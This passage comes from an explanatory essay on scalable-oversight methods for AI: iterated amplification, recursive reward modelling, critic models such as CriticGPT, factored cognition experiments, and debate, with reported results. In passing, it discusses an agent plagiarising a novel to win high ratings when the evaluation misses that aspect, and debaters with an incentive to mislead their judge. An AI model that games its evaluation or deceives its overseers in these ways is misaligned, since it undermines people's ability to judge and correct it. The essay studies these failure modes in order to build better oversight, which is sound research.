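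In the pineapple example, an imitator could also ask the three right subquestions, get the right answers, and then multiply 12 million by 2 instead of by 2/52. It would conclude that Denmark contains 24 million pineapples, even though nearly all of its reasoning would look like the expert's.

Christiano thought amplification could never avoid this problem by using a big enough model, because the model has to imitate an expert who is working with that same model. He also pointed out that to imitate the expert, a model that produces an answer piece by piece has to predict each piece from the ones before it, which may be harder than coming up with a complete answer of its own. He concluded that amplification needs either a better method of imitation or some reinforcement learning.

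Leike and colleagues concede that imitation may be less economically competitive than recursive reward modelling, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether judging results really is easier than producing them. Hubinger does expect imitation of human language to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He also notes that if hard problems require flashes of insight that HCH can't reproduce, imitative amplification will fall short however well the model is trained.

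### Judging the novel instead of writing it

When Christiano adds reinforcement learning to amplification, the model usually produces two answers and the human picks the better one, asking the model subquestions while deciding. The human no longer has to write an answer or show how to reach one. This is very close to recursive reward modelling.

In Leike and colleagues' version, the user first trains an agent A1 by ordinary reward modelling, on tasks simple enough for the user to judge alone. Agent A(k−1) then helps the user evaluate what agent A(k) does, and A(k) learns from this feedback in the same way. The helper might summarise a large amount of material, look up facts, interpret the inner workings of A(k), or solve a subproblem the user gives it.

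Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give feedback on each attempt, the user would have to read an entire novel, and training might take thousands of attempts. So assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. Each job is simpler than writing a novel because it deals with one aspect of the book and requires much less text. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can train the assistants by reward modelling too.

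A commenter under Vika's post found this confusing and asked how it applied to working out 1+2+3+4 by having agents compute 1+2 and 3+4 separately. Leike replied that this sounded like an example of imitating expert reasoning. Recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation. The agent can do the task itself in any way, so an agent writing a novel doesn't have to write the plot before the dialogue.

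Leike and colleagues use a formula from logic to describe what the extra level adds. With ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a behaviour x that the user approves of:

∃x.φ(x)

This reads "there is an x for which φ is true", where φ stands for the user's approval. With one level of help the formula becomes:

∃x∀y.φ(x,y)

This reads "there is an x such that, for every y, φ is true of x and y". In Leike's example, x is a plan and y is a weakness in it. One agent proposes the plan, and its assistant looks for the most serious weakness. The user considers whether the weakness is real and how much it matters, and φ(x,y) is true if the plan is still acceptable. If the assistant always finds the most serious weakness, the user can judge the plan by considering only that one.

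Real assistants won't always find it, so "for every y" becomes "for every y that the assistant happened to think of", which is a much weaker guarantee. Christiano called the analogy loose for this kind of reason, since training doesn't really find the best action at each level.

The user also has to cover every aspect of the result that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects an aspect, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. If assistants check the plot, the prose and the characters but not plagiarism, the agent could copy a successful novel and be rated very highly. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits, or judging the division by what eventually happens in the real world. The first suggestion seems helpful, but it depends on the critic thinking of plagiarism.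 They also leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

Hubinger argues that this counts as amplification, with reward modelling as the distillation step. In his notation, Amp(M) is people giving feedback with M's help, and training produces a new M that maximises the reward learned from that feedback. So amplification improves how well results are judged, and distillation trains the model to do better by those judgements.

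This fits the formula well if all the agents are versions of one model at different times. But as Hubinger notes, recursive reward modelling can also use different models, and then the fit is looser. There is still help and training at every level, but the new model isn't the one that helps in the next round. For example, the novelist may never help to evaluate anything, and the spelling checker will never write a novel. Christiano accepted recursive reward modelling as an instance without drawing this distinction, but the version with different models arguably counts only on a generous reading of the formula.

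Hubinger also says that an agent trained on human verdicts can come up with ideas no human would produce and learn strategies that pay off only in the long term. But while people can picture HCH, the limit of imitative amplification, the corresponding tree for recursive reward modelling contains models at every level, each shaped by its own reward process, and Hubinger finds it hard to picture what that tree would do.

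### Models that write critiques

Researchers have tested the first level of this scheme by training models to criticise other models' work. Leike co-authored two of the main studies, both at OpenAI.

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries that answered a particular question about a text. For example, one model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom and missed that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. People who also saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, without taking appreciably longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people without the critiques, and gave lower ratings.

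But people who read eight criticisms might agree with some bad ones. To check this, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. People found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers judged about the same share of the criticisms to be valid in both groups (71% with help and 73% without), so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

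In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found one or merely sounded convincing. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

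On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, although the human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques lowered it that much only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

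These two studies are also evidence about whether imitation stays competitive. The 2022 critic learned mainly by imitating critiques that people had written, and people found its critiques substantially less helpful than human ones. The 2024 critic learned from people's verdicts on critiques, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones. These results fit the idea that training on verdicts can make a model better than the people who train it, while training on demonstrations usually can't. But the later model was also much more capable to begin with, and even ChatGPT without the special training caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, so the change of method can't explain all of the improvement.

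McAleese and colleagues call their approach only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate. They also didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would write better code, because that would have been too expensive. So they tested the amplification step and assumed that distillation would follow. The results for amplification were mixed. People working with the critic wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but not more comprehensive than the critic alone. They did make the critiques more accurate, by removing some of the bugs that the critic had made up.

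Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, looked at what happens with more levels. They gave multiple-choice questions to 32 annotators. At the first level a person answers the question. At the next, a person reads two answers and criticises them before choosing. Then a person reads two of those critiques, and so on. In some tests people had written all the earlier material, and in others a model had. The figures are the percentage of questions that people got right:

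| Test and source of the earlier material | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| School maths, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Harder maths, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder maths, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Advanced English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

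When the material comes from humans, accuracy rises at every level. Some of this gain comes from using more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the higher levels with majority votes that took the same effort. In school maths, a majority vote of five people reached 81.8% accuracy, well below the 90.6% for a critique of critiques. In English reading, a majority vote among ordinary critiques was about as accurate as a critique of critiques.

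With the models' material, the first level of criticism helps a lot, the second helps a bit more, and accuracy falls at the third in all three rows. If these tests had 64 questions each, as the human ones did, the falls are only one to three questions and could easily be chance. Still, the scheme is meant to let people supervise a model several levels up, and these results are weak evidence that they can.

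### When the help misleads the judge

People may also defer to an assistant that is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people evaluated answers from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with the model. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants checked the model's answers online, some with its guidance on how to do so. With or without guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

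Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people and a model together had outperformed either alone. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy involves very little evaluation, and it will work less well as models improve because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't.

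The kind of help seems to matter considerably. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each, and gave a verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When humans handled only those sentences and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the humans also saw evidence the AI had found.

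That last gain depended on the AI leaving out its explanations, confidence and verdicts. When raters saw these as well, they relied on the AI too much. For the fantasy novel, this suggests that an assistant should extract the passages about a character and let the user decide whether the character develops, though literary criticism may well differ from fact-checking. As raters improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. Jain and colleagues therefore think the right form of help changes over time, which complicates a scheme meant to run for many rounds.

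Besides the novel, Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that carries out experiments and writes a research paper while another agent reviews the work. This was hypothetical in 2018, but researchers can now test parts of it. In the small study that compared reviewers' critiques with their ratings, four other people rated the same paper after reading a single AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The ratings may have converged because the critique was informative or because everyone anchored on it. If they anchored, four people with one assistant provide much less than four independent opinions.

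It's hard to tell a good review from a persuasive one without knowing what is wrong with the paper. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains a small model to assess whether papers are sound, asked seven researchers to rank two anonymous reviews each, with a different paper for each researcher. This measures which review an expert prefers, which may not be the correct one. *Tampered ML* (2026) avoids the problem by planting the flaws, much as the CriticGPT study did. It gives frontier models two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that differ by one flaw, and asks which is sounder. The models miss many of the flaws, and their choices depend partly on which proposal comes first. They also favour proposals that are specific, transparent about procedure and conventional, even when the flaw lies in those features. A real reviewer has a harder job, because a paper can have several interacting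 weaknesses and doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

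## Factored cognition: splitting a task into parts

Factored cognition is about how to divide a task into parts, whatever the result is for. The expert who demonstrates a Fermi estimate and the user who judges a novel with assistants both need a good way to do this. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, uses the name for mechanisms that split reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks.

"Factored cognition" can refer to a mechanism, a hypothesis or a research programme. A mechanism is a particular way to split up work, such as Mosaic, a prototype web app in which people recursively break questions into subquestions. The hypothesis, as *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* informally states it, is that every question has easier subquestions whose answers settle it. If that is true, repeated splitting should eventually produce questions that a smart person can answer in 15 minutes.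 The research programme tests how far the hypothesis is true. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists some of the work, including Mosaic and an experiment with programmers.

None of these is a training procedure, since people can split up questions and combine the answers without any model learning anything. Factored cognition can supply the framework's amplification step, because a worker who can hand out subquestions can do more than one who can't. But it has no distillation step, and nothing in it makes the cycle repeat, as Christiano pointed out in correcting Leike, who had listed it as an instance of amplification.

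Amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis. Suppose X can already answer very hard questions, and H wants to use X to answer even harder ones. H has to split each harder question into questions that X can handle. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, if H can't do this at some level of difficulty, progress might stop there. The guide adds that designers could amplify a model in some other way, but the result would no longer approximate HCH, and they would need a different argument for its safety.

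The hypothesis is trivially true of anything a computer can do, since computers break every problem into tiny operations. But nobody can follow a language model's reasoning by reading its multiplications. The hypothesis is only interesting if the people who work on the pieces can understand them, and if somebody can find the right pieces without first solving the problem.

### A nurse's journey home

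Take one small question about the transit designs: under design B, could a nurse whose shift ends at 2 a.m. get home within an hour? The worker who receives this question asks three others:

- Where do most of the hospital's night nurses live? (This worker sees a staff survey, and answers "the northern suburbs".)
- When does the first bus after 2 a.m. leave the hospital for the northern suburbs? (This one sees a timetable, and answers "2.20".)
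- How long does that bus take? (This one sees a route plan, and answers "35 minutes".)

The first worker adds 20 minutes of waiting to 35 minutes of travel, gets 55, and answers yes. None of the other workers knew the question was about getting home within an hour, and the worker with the timetable didn't know it was about nurses.

Now suppose the timetable has a separate page for Sundays, when the first bus leaves at 3.10. The worker, reasonably, looked at the weekday page. All three subanswers are right for weekdays, but the final answer is wrong for anyone who works on Saturday night. Someone who had seen the whole question might have remembered that hospitals are open at weekends. The worker could also have replied "it depends on the day", and a good mechanism should allow that reply, but the worker would first have to notice that the day matters.

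The task can therefore fail because a worker gets their piece wrong, or because the split leaves something out even though every worker succeeds. These failures need different remedies.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

The effect of errors in the parts looks discouraging at first. If an answer needs 100 independent subanswers, and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, the same as the chance of alignment surviving a hundred rounds of amplification. With a million subanswers, the chance is practically zero.

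If a checker catches 90% of the wrong subanswers, sends those back for a new attempt, and never rejects a right one, the error rate per subanswer falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of getting all 100 right rises to about 90%.

Voting can do even better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a rule under which a large language model (LLM) keeps answering the same subquestion until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

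1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.99 this gives:

| Lead required | One subanswer right | All 100 right | All 1,000,000 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 99% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 99.99% | 99% | almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 36% |
| 4 votes | 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes just over four attempts per subquestion on average. So about four times the work turns a task that was certain to fail into one that nearly always succeeds. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

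All of this assumes that repeated attempts at the same subquestion fail independently. Suppose a model always gets 99 of the 100 subquestions right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it never gets all 100 right, and voting can't change that. If it gets the difficult one wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, voting lowers the right answer's chance of winning from 40% with one attempt to 16% when the winning answer must lead by four votes.

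Correlation between errors on different subquestions can be harmless or even helpful. If a model gets all 100 subquestions wrong 1% of the time and all of them right otherwise, the chance of a perfect set is 99%, compared with 37% if each answer independently had a 1% chance of being wrong. Voting fails when errors are correlated between the attempts that are supposed to check one another.

Voting can't repair a bad split either. A hundred workers given the same question about the bus would probably all check the weekday timetable and answer 2.20.

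### Ten minutes each

Ought's early work used people, without any machine learning. In relay programming, programmers worked on puzzles like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some code to solve. One such problem is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. A good programmer might need several hours to solve it. In the relay, each person worked for only ten minutes before someone else continued from their notes and code.

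One participant later recalled that some problems came with a ten-page document about everything people had tried, and that reading it could use up the ten minutes. This participant made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which you can do without knowing what the test is for. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the time people spend passing on and absorbing context can cancel out the benefit of having more people.

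Ought (2020) then tried the easier task of dividing up the checking of an existing argument. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. For instance, an argument for the false claim that a critic loved a film might depend on a step that treats "two and a half hours long" as praise, which a participant can find implausible without reading the review.

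Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had no supporting argument to examine. With one or two levels of argument they did better than chance, and this held across several ways of analysing the results. The baseline shows that they weren't just guessing from the claims themselves. But Ought describes the analysis as exploratory, says the experiment had methodological limitations, and claims only that the method distinguishes some valid arguments from some invalid ones. The researchers had also done the splitting in advance.

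### Summarising books that the judges haven't read

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) combined task splitting with training. Leike and Christiano, from the two sides of the 2018 exchange, managed the OpenAI team that did the work.

The model was GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. The books in training averaged over 100,000 words, so a simple program cut each one into chunks. GPT-3 summarised each chunk, then summarised about ten of these summaries together, and so on until there was one summary of the whole book. The researchers also included earlier summaries from the same level in its input for context.

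People supplied the training signal by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two attempts by the model. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, either a chunk of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so they didn't need to have read the book. Asking people to read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one and score summaries of it from 1 to 7. The readers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 and over 15% a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's were still far worse. They often read like lists of events, and the scores for whole books were lower than for any of the separate tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate from one level of summary to the next.

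For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage, and reported that he asked for her hand in marriage. A judge one level up, working from the lower-level summaries, would see a marriage proposal in the source text and might well prefer the summary that kept it in. Given that text, the judge would be right. One advantage of the tree is that a reader can trace the proposal back down to the original passage, but the reader must first suspect an error.

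Training also worked poorly at the higher levels. A model trained only on the first small part of the tree did about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspect, among other things, that each round of training changed the summaries used as input at the higher levels.

They call the project an instance of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and say it can also count as recursive reward modelling. This is fair in that the model's own summaries help people to judge its next ones, and the model learns from those judgements. But they did not distil the whole tree into a model that reads a book and summarises it in one go. That would have needed a model that could take a much larger input, and wouldn't have saved much computation because most of the work is at the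 bottom of the tree. So the project fits amplification less closely than the 2018 puzzles, in which X did learn to answer without splitting.

### A million moves without a mistake

Later systems have split tasks much further, mostly without the training. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and D disks, it takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more. Meyerson and colleagues tried 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

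The system used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer only once it had a lead of three votes, and discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tended to come from reasoning that had gone wrong. It made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model.

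The task had to be split this finely for the voting to work. With a 1% error rate per move, a call that made 1,000 moves would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, so collecting enough matching votes would be very expensive.

The model's errors were mostly independent. GPT-4.1 mini, run twice on 10,000 sample steps, got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Discarding the confused answers made these shared errors rarer. A less uniform task could easily include a few steps where the model usually makes the same mistake, and one such step would be enough to spoil the result.

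The result is impressive as error correction, but it provides little evidence about the hypothesis, because the prompt already contained the strategy. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They report promising results from preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which models proposed the splits and voted on them. They consider the central open question to be whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps.

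### Models that choose their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the task. Their system stores a long input in a programming environment instead of feeding it to the model directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it up, and call a model on each piece. Because the calls come from code, a short loop can launch thousands of them.

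The researchers varied the depth. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call a model on a piece of the input, and at greater depths those helpers can call helpers of their own. In the tests with GPT-5, the helpers were the smaller GPT-5 mini. The scores are out of 100:

| Task and main model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
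| Compare all pairs of entries, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Compare all pairs of entries, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Label and count entries, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Label and count entries, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Questions about a body of code, GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about a body of code, Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

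Splitting a task helps most when it consists of many similar judgements, such as comparing every pair of entries in a long list. On questions about code, Qwen3-Coder did best without helpers, and on the counting task it got worse with depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes often and which spread when its helpers also write code. GPT-5 makes fewer of these errors and usually gains from extra depth.

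In another experiment, more directly relevant to the hypothesis, they gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. It solved 38.7% of them on its own, 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to split up the problems. In mathematics, recursive calls alone lowered its success rate from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32.0%. In chess, recursive calls raised its success rate from 36.6% to 93.0% without any hints. So a model that is free to split a problem may do much worse than one that just tries to solve it, and some of the gain in these systems comes from people who already know how to split the problem well.

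Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on 1,000 records of Qwen3-Coder working in this way, which improved the smaller model's scores by a median of 28%. This resembles the way H' learned to imitate the expert in the 2018 experiment. But the teacher was a different and larger model, and the amplification loop was not completed, because no model learned to give the final answers directly and then helped with harder questions.

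In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model splits a task as it writes. When it produces a special marker followed by a question, it pauses and a new copy starts. The new copy sees only the question, may call further copies, and passes back only its answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a stack. This is about as strict a version of factored cognition as one could build. It also shares HCH's problem with questions that never get smaller, since a chain of calls that never returns an answer leaves the result undefined.

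### Questions that resist splitting

Most of the tasks that have gone well so far can be split into parts in obvious ways, but the hypothesis covers every question, including those that seem to need one person to hold a lot in mind at once.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a mystery novel. A glove in chapter 2 may matter in chapter 30, but whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to mention it. A decent fix is to go back and ask about gloves in every earlier chapter once the ending reveals that the glove matters, which is easy if the system keeps the full text available. Their other example is harder to handle. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Workers could look for signs of resentment in every chapter, but only if somebody thinks to ask, whereas an ordinary reader would notice it unprompted. Wu and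 colleagues think that learning how to split the task, instead of using a fixed rule, might solve some of these problems but perhaps not all.

Learning a new field raises a different difficulty. Somebody halfway through a mathematics textbook has done the easier exercises and has a feeling for which methods work. A worker with only 15 minutes has neither that practice nor that feeling. Previous workers can write down definitions, examples and advice, but the relay programmers found that notes take time to read, and a feeling for a subject may be hard to write down.

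Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the workers don't need to learn as a student does, because there can be so many of them. If each worker consults two others and the tree has 100 levels, it contains about 10^30 workers, who could try approaches that would be far too wasteful for one person. Experiments with a few dozen people therefore can't refute the hypothesis. With perfect distillation, about a hundred rounds of amplification would be enough to approximate such a tree, but perfect distillation is a strong assumption. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that HCH could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but that a model trained by amplification could not, because there may be no fast method for it to learn.

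The hardest questions to split are probably those whose right split becomes clear only after somebody has solved them. Suppose nobody had yet proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's proof divides into easy steps. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so this number must have one that isn't on the list. For the primes up to 13, the number is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Three workers who had never met could each confirm one of these steps in a few minutes. But to split the question this way, somebody would first have to think of multiplying the primes and adding 1, which is most of the proof.

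One response is to treat finding a split as its own question. A worker first asks "how should we approach this?" and then asks others to carry out the answer. This can help when the approach is easier to find than the solution, but with the primes it mostly moves the difficulty to finding the approach. People also tend to find good subquestions by answering bad ones. Somebody who works on a problem for months can alternate between asking and answering thousands of times, while a worker with 15 minutes can do so only a few times.

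Another response is to try many splits and keep the ones that make progress, or to train a model on splits that have worked before. The effect of hints on GPT-5.2 suggests that this could help a lot. It should work best where a later check can separate good splits from bad ones, as with a proof. There may be no such check for the choice between two transit systems.

The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis better for checking answers than for finding them. Ought's participants could examine an argument one step at a time because somebody had already written it. H may be unable to find a good split even when one exists, and *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives this possibility as a motivation for debate, where the models have to come up with the arguments.

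## Debate: one path through a tree of arguments

When the person in charge can't find a good way to split a question, a capable model might. Debate relies on this possibility. Two models compete for a judge's verdict, and in doing so they choose which parts of the question the judge looks at. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, write that they found the idea while trying to understand amplification better. Christiano later declined to call debate an instance of amplification, which was his own framework.

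### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two players, Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the player who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One player's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each does best by maximising its chance of winning.

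The players learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and reinforcement learning makes the moves that won more likely. As Bob gets better at finding flaws, Alice has to give answers with fewer of them. Since human judges are expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues observe that programs that learn Go by self-play already follow this scheme, with the rules of Go as the judge.

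Alice and Bob each choose which answer to defend. They may choose the same one, and they should if the right answer is easy to defend. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, a player who opens with a falsehood will usually lose to one who exposes it, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

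The nurse who finishes at 2 a.m. wants to be home within an hour. Alice says that design B allows this, with 20 minutes of waiting and 35 on the bus. Bob says that it doesn't, because on Sundays the first bus leaves at 3.10. Alice replies that the night buses run at the same times all week. Bob points to the Sunday page of the timetable, and the judge reads one line of it. The judge never opens the staff survey or the route plan, because Bob didn't dispute them, even though he would have gained by finding a fault in them. When separate workers handled this question, the one with the timetable had no particular reason to think about Sundays, but Bob does, because finding the problem wins him the game.

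Alice can't avoid losing by switching to a different argument, because a player who abandons a line of argument loses. This rule keeps the debate to a single path through all the points and counterpoints the players could have raised. It also means Bob only has to defeat one of Alice's claims, however many she makes.

Questions that one fact can settle suit this format best. Choosing between two transit systems is harder because it depends on many considerations, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that one player could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but are unsure about other cases. Eight years later, Irving was among those who criticised debate for still handling dependent pieces of evidence badly.

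### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models could not hold such an argument in 2018, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. Each player named a digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it gave the win to the player whose digit looked more likely.

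The judge alone was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the six pixels came from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. This was a fairly strict test, because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies about an image to score. The honest player did much worse when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, winning only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

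The experiment is mainly of historical interest. The researchers decided beforehand which player would be honest, and neither player learned anything. Both chose each pixel with a search that tried 10,000 continuations. So the result suggests that a strong honest player beats a strong liar at this game, but the experiment didn't test whether training would produce an honest player.

### Is the judge's help amplification?

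Christiano left debate out because it lacks the two steps of his framework. Debate has one game and one training process, and nobody assembles a better answerer for the model to copy.

The two steps are easier to see from the judge's side. A planner who has read the exchange about night buses can evaluate Alice's answer better than one who has read only the answer. Hubinger found this kind of amplification in recursive reward modelling, where assistants improve the judging and the new model then learns to do well by those judgements. In debate, too, the exchange improves the verdicts, and training on those verdicts improves the players, who then argue the next debate, while a person sets the standard. Each turn of the debate also narrows the question, which is at least a loose form of splitting it.

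Christiano accepted recursive reward modelling as an instance of amplification. One level of that scheme, in which one model proposes a plan and another looks for its worst weakness, has the same logical form as a two-turn debate. It's hard to see how the form alone could make recursive reward modelling an instance of amplification but not debate.

A better way to separate them is by who supplies the help. In the 2018 puzzles, training rewarded each copy of X only for matching the answer that H and X would reach together, so no copy gained from leading H to a particular conclusion. In a debate, everything the judge hears comes from players who win or lose by the verdict, which gives them a motive both to search hard for flaws and to mislead.

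Irving and colleagues make a similar comparison by dividing amplification into three jobs. An Answerer answers questions, a Questioner thinks of subquestions, and a Checker combines the subanswers. The Answerer corresponds to one debater, the Questioner to the other, and the Checker to the judge. However, the Questioner learns by imitating people's subquestions, while a debater learns by beating its opponent. They note that designers could remove much of this difference by training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers or by giving debaters human statements to imitate.

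Leike's claim therefore holds as long as the help can come from opponents instead of a team. Christiano's definition doesn't mention a team, so the case for counting debate as amplification is better than his reply suggests. Some hybrids fit the definition more easily. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a judge who can start further debates to help decide the first one, using the debaters from the previous round of training. This version has help, training and repetition in the same order as Christiano's formula. Hubinger has also proposed combining debate and amplification.

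### Would they succeed or fail together?

Christiano said that he and Irving believed debate and iterated amplification were nearly equivalent, in that probably either both will work or neither will. This belief matters more to Wei Dai's worry about correlated bets than whether debate is called a form of amplification.

This belief is supported partly by complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in "polynomial time", meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve unaided form the class P. If a player proposes an answer and the program only has to check it, the class is NP. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving one. Letting an opponent reply raises the class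 by one level, and each further turn adds another. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can reach so far. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose that Alice claims there are 19. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half, Alice divides it again, and so on:

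| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | upper half |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | upper half |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | upper half |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | upper half |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | upper half |
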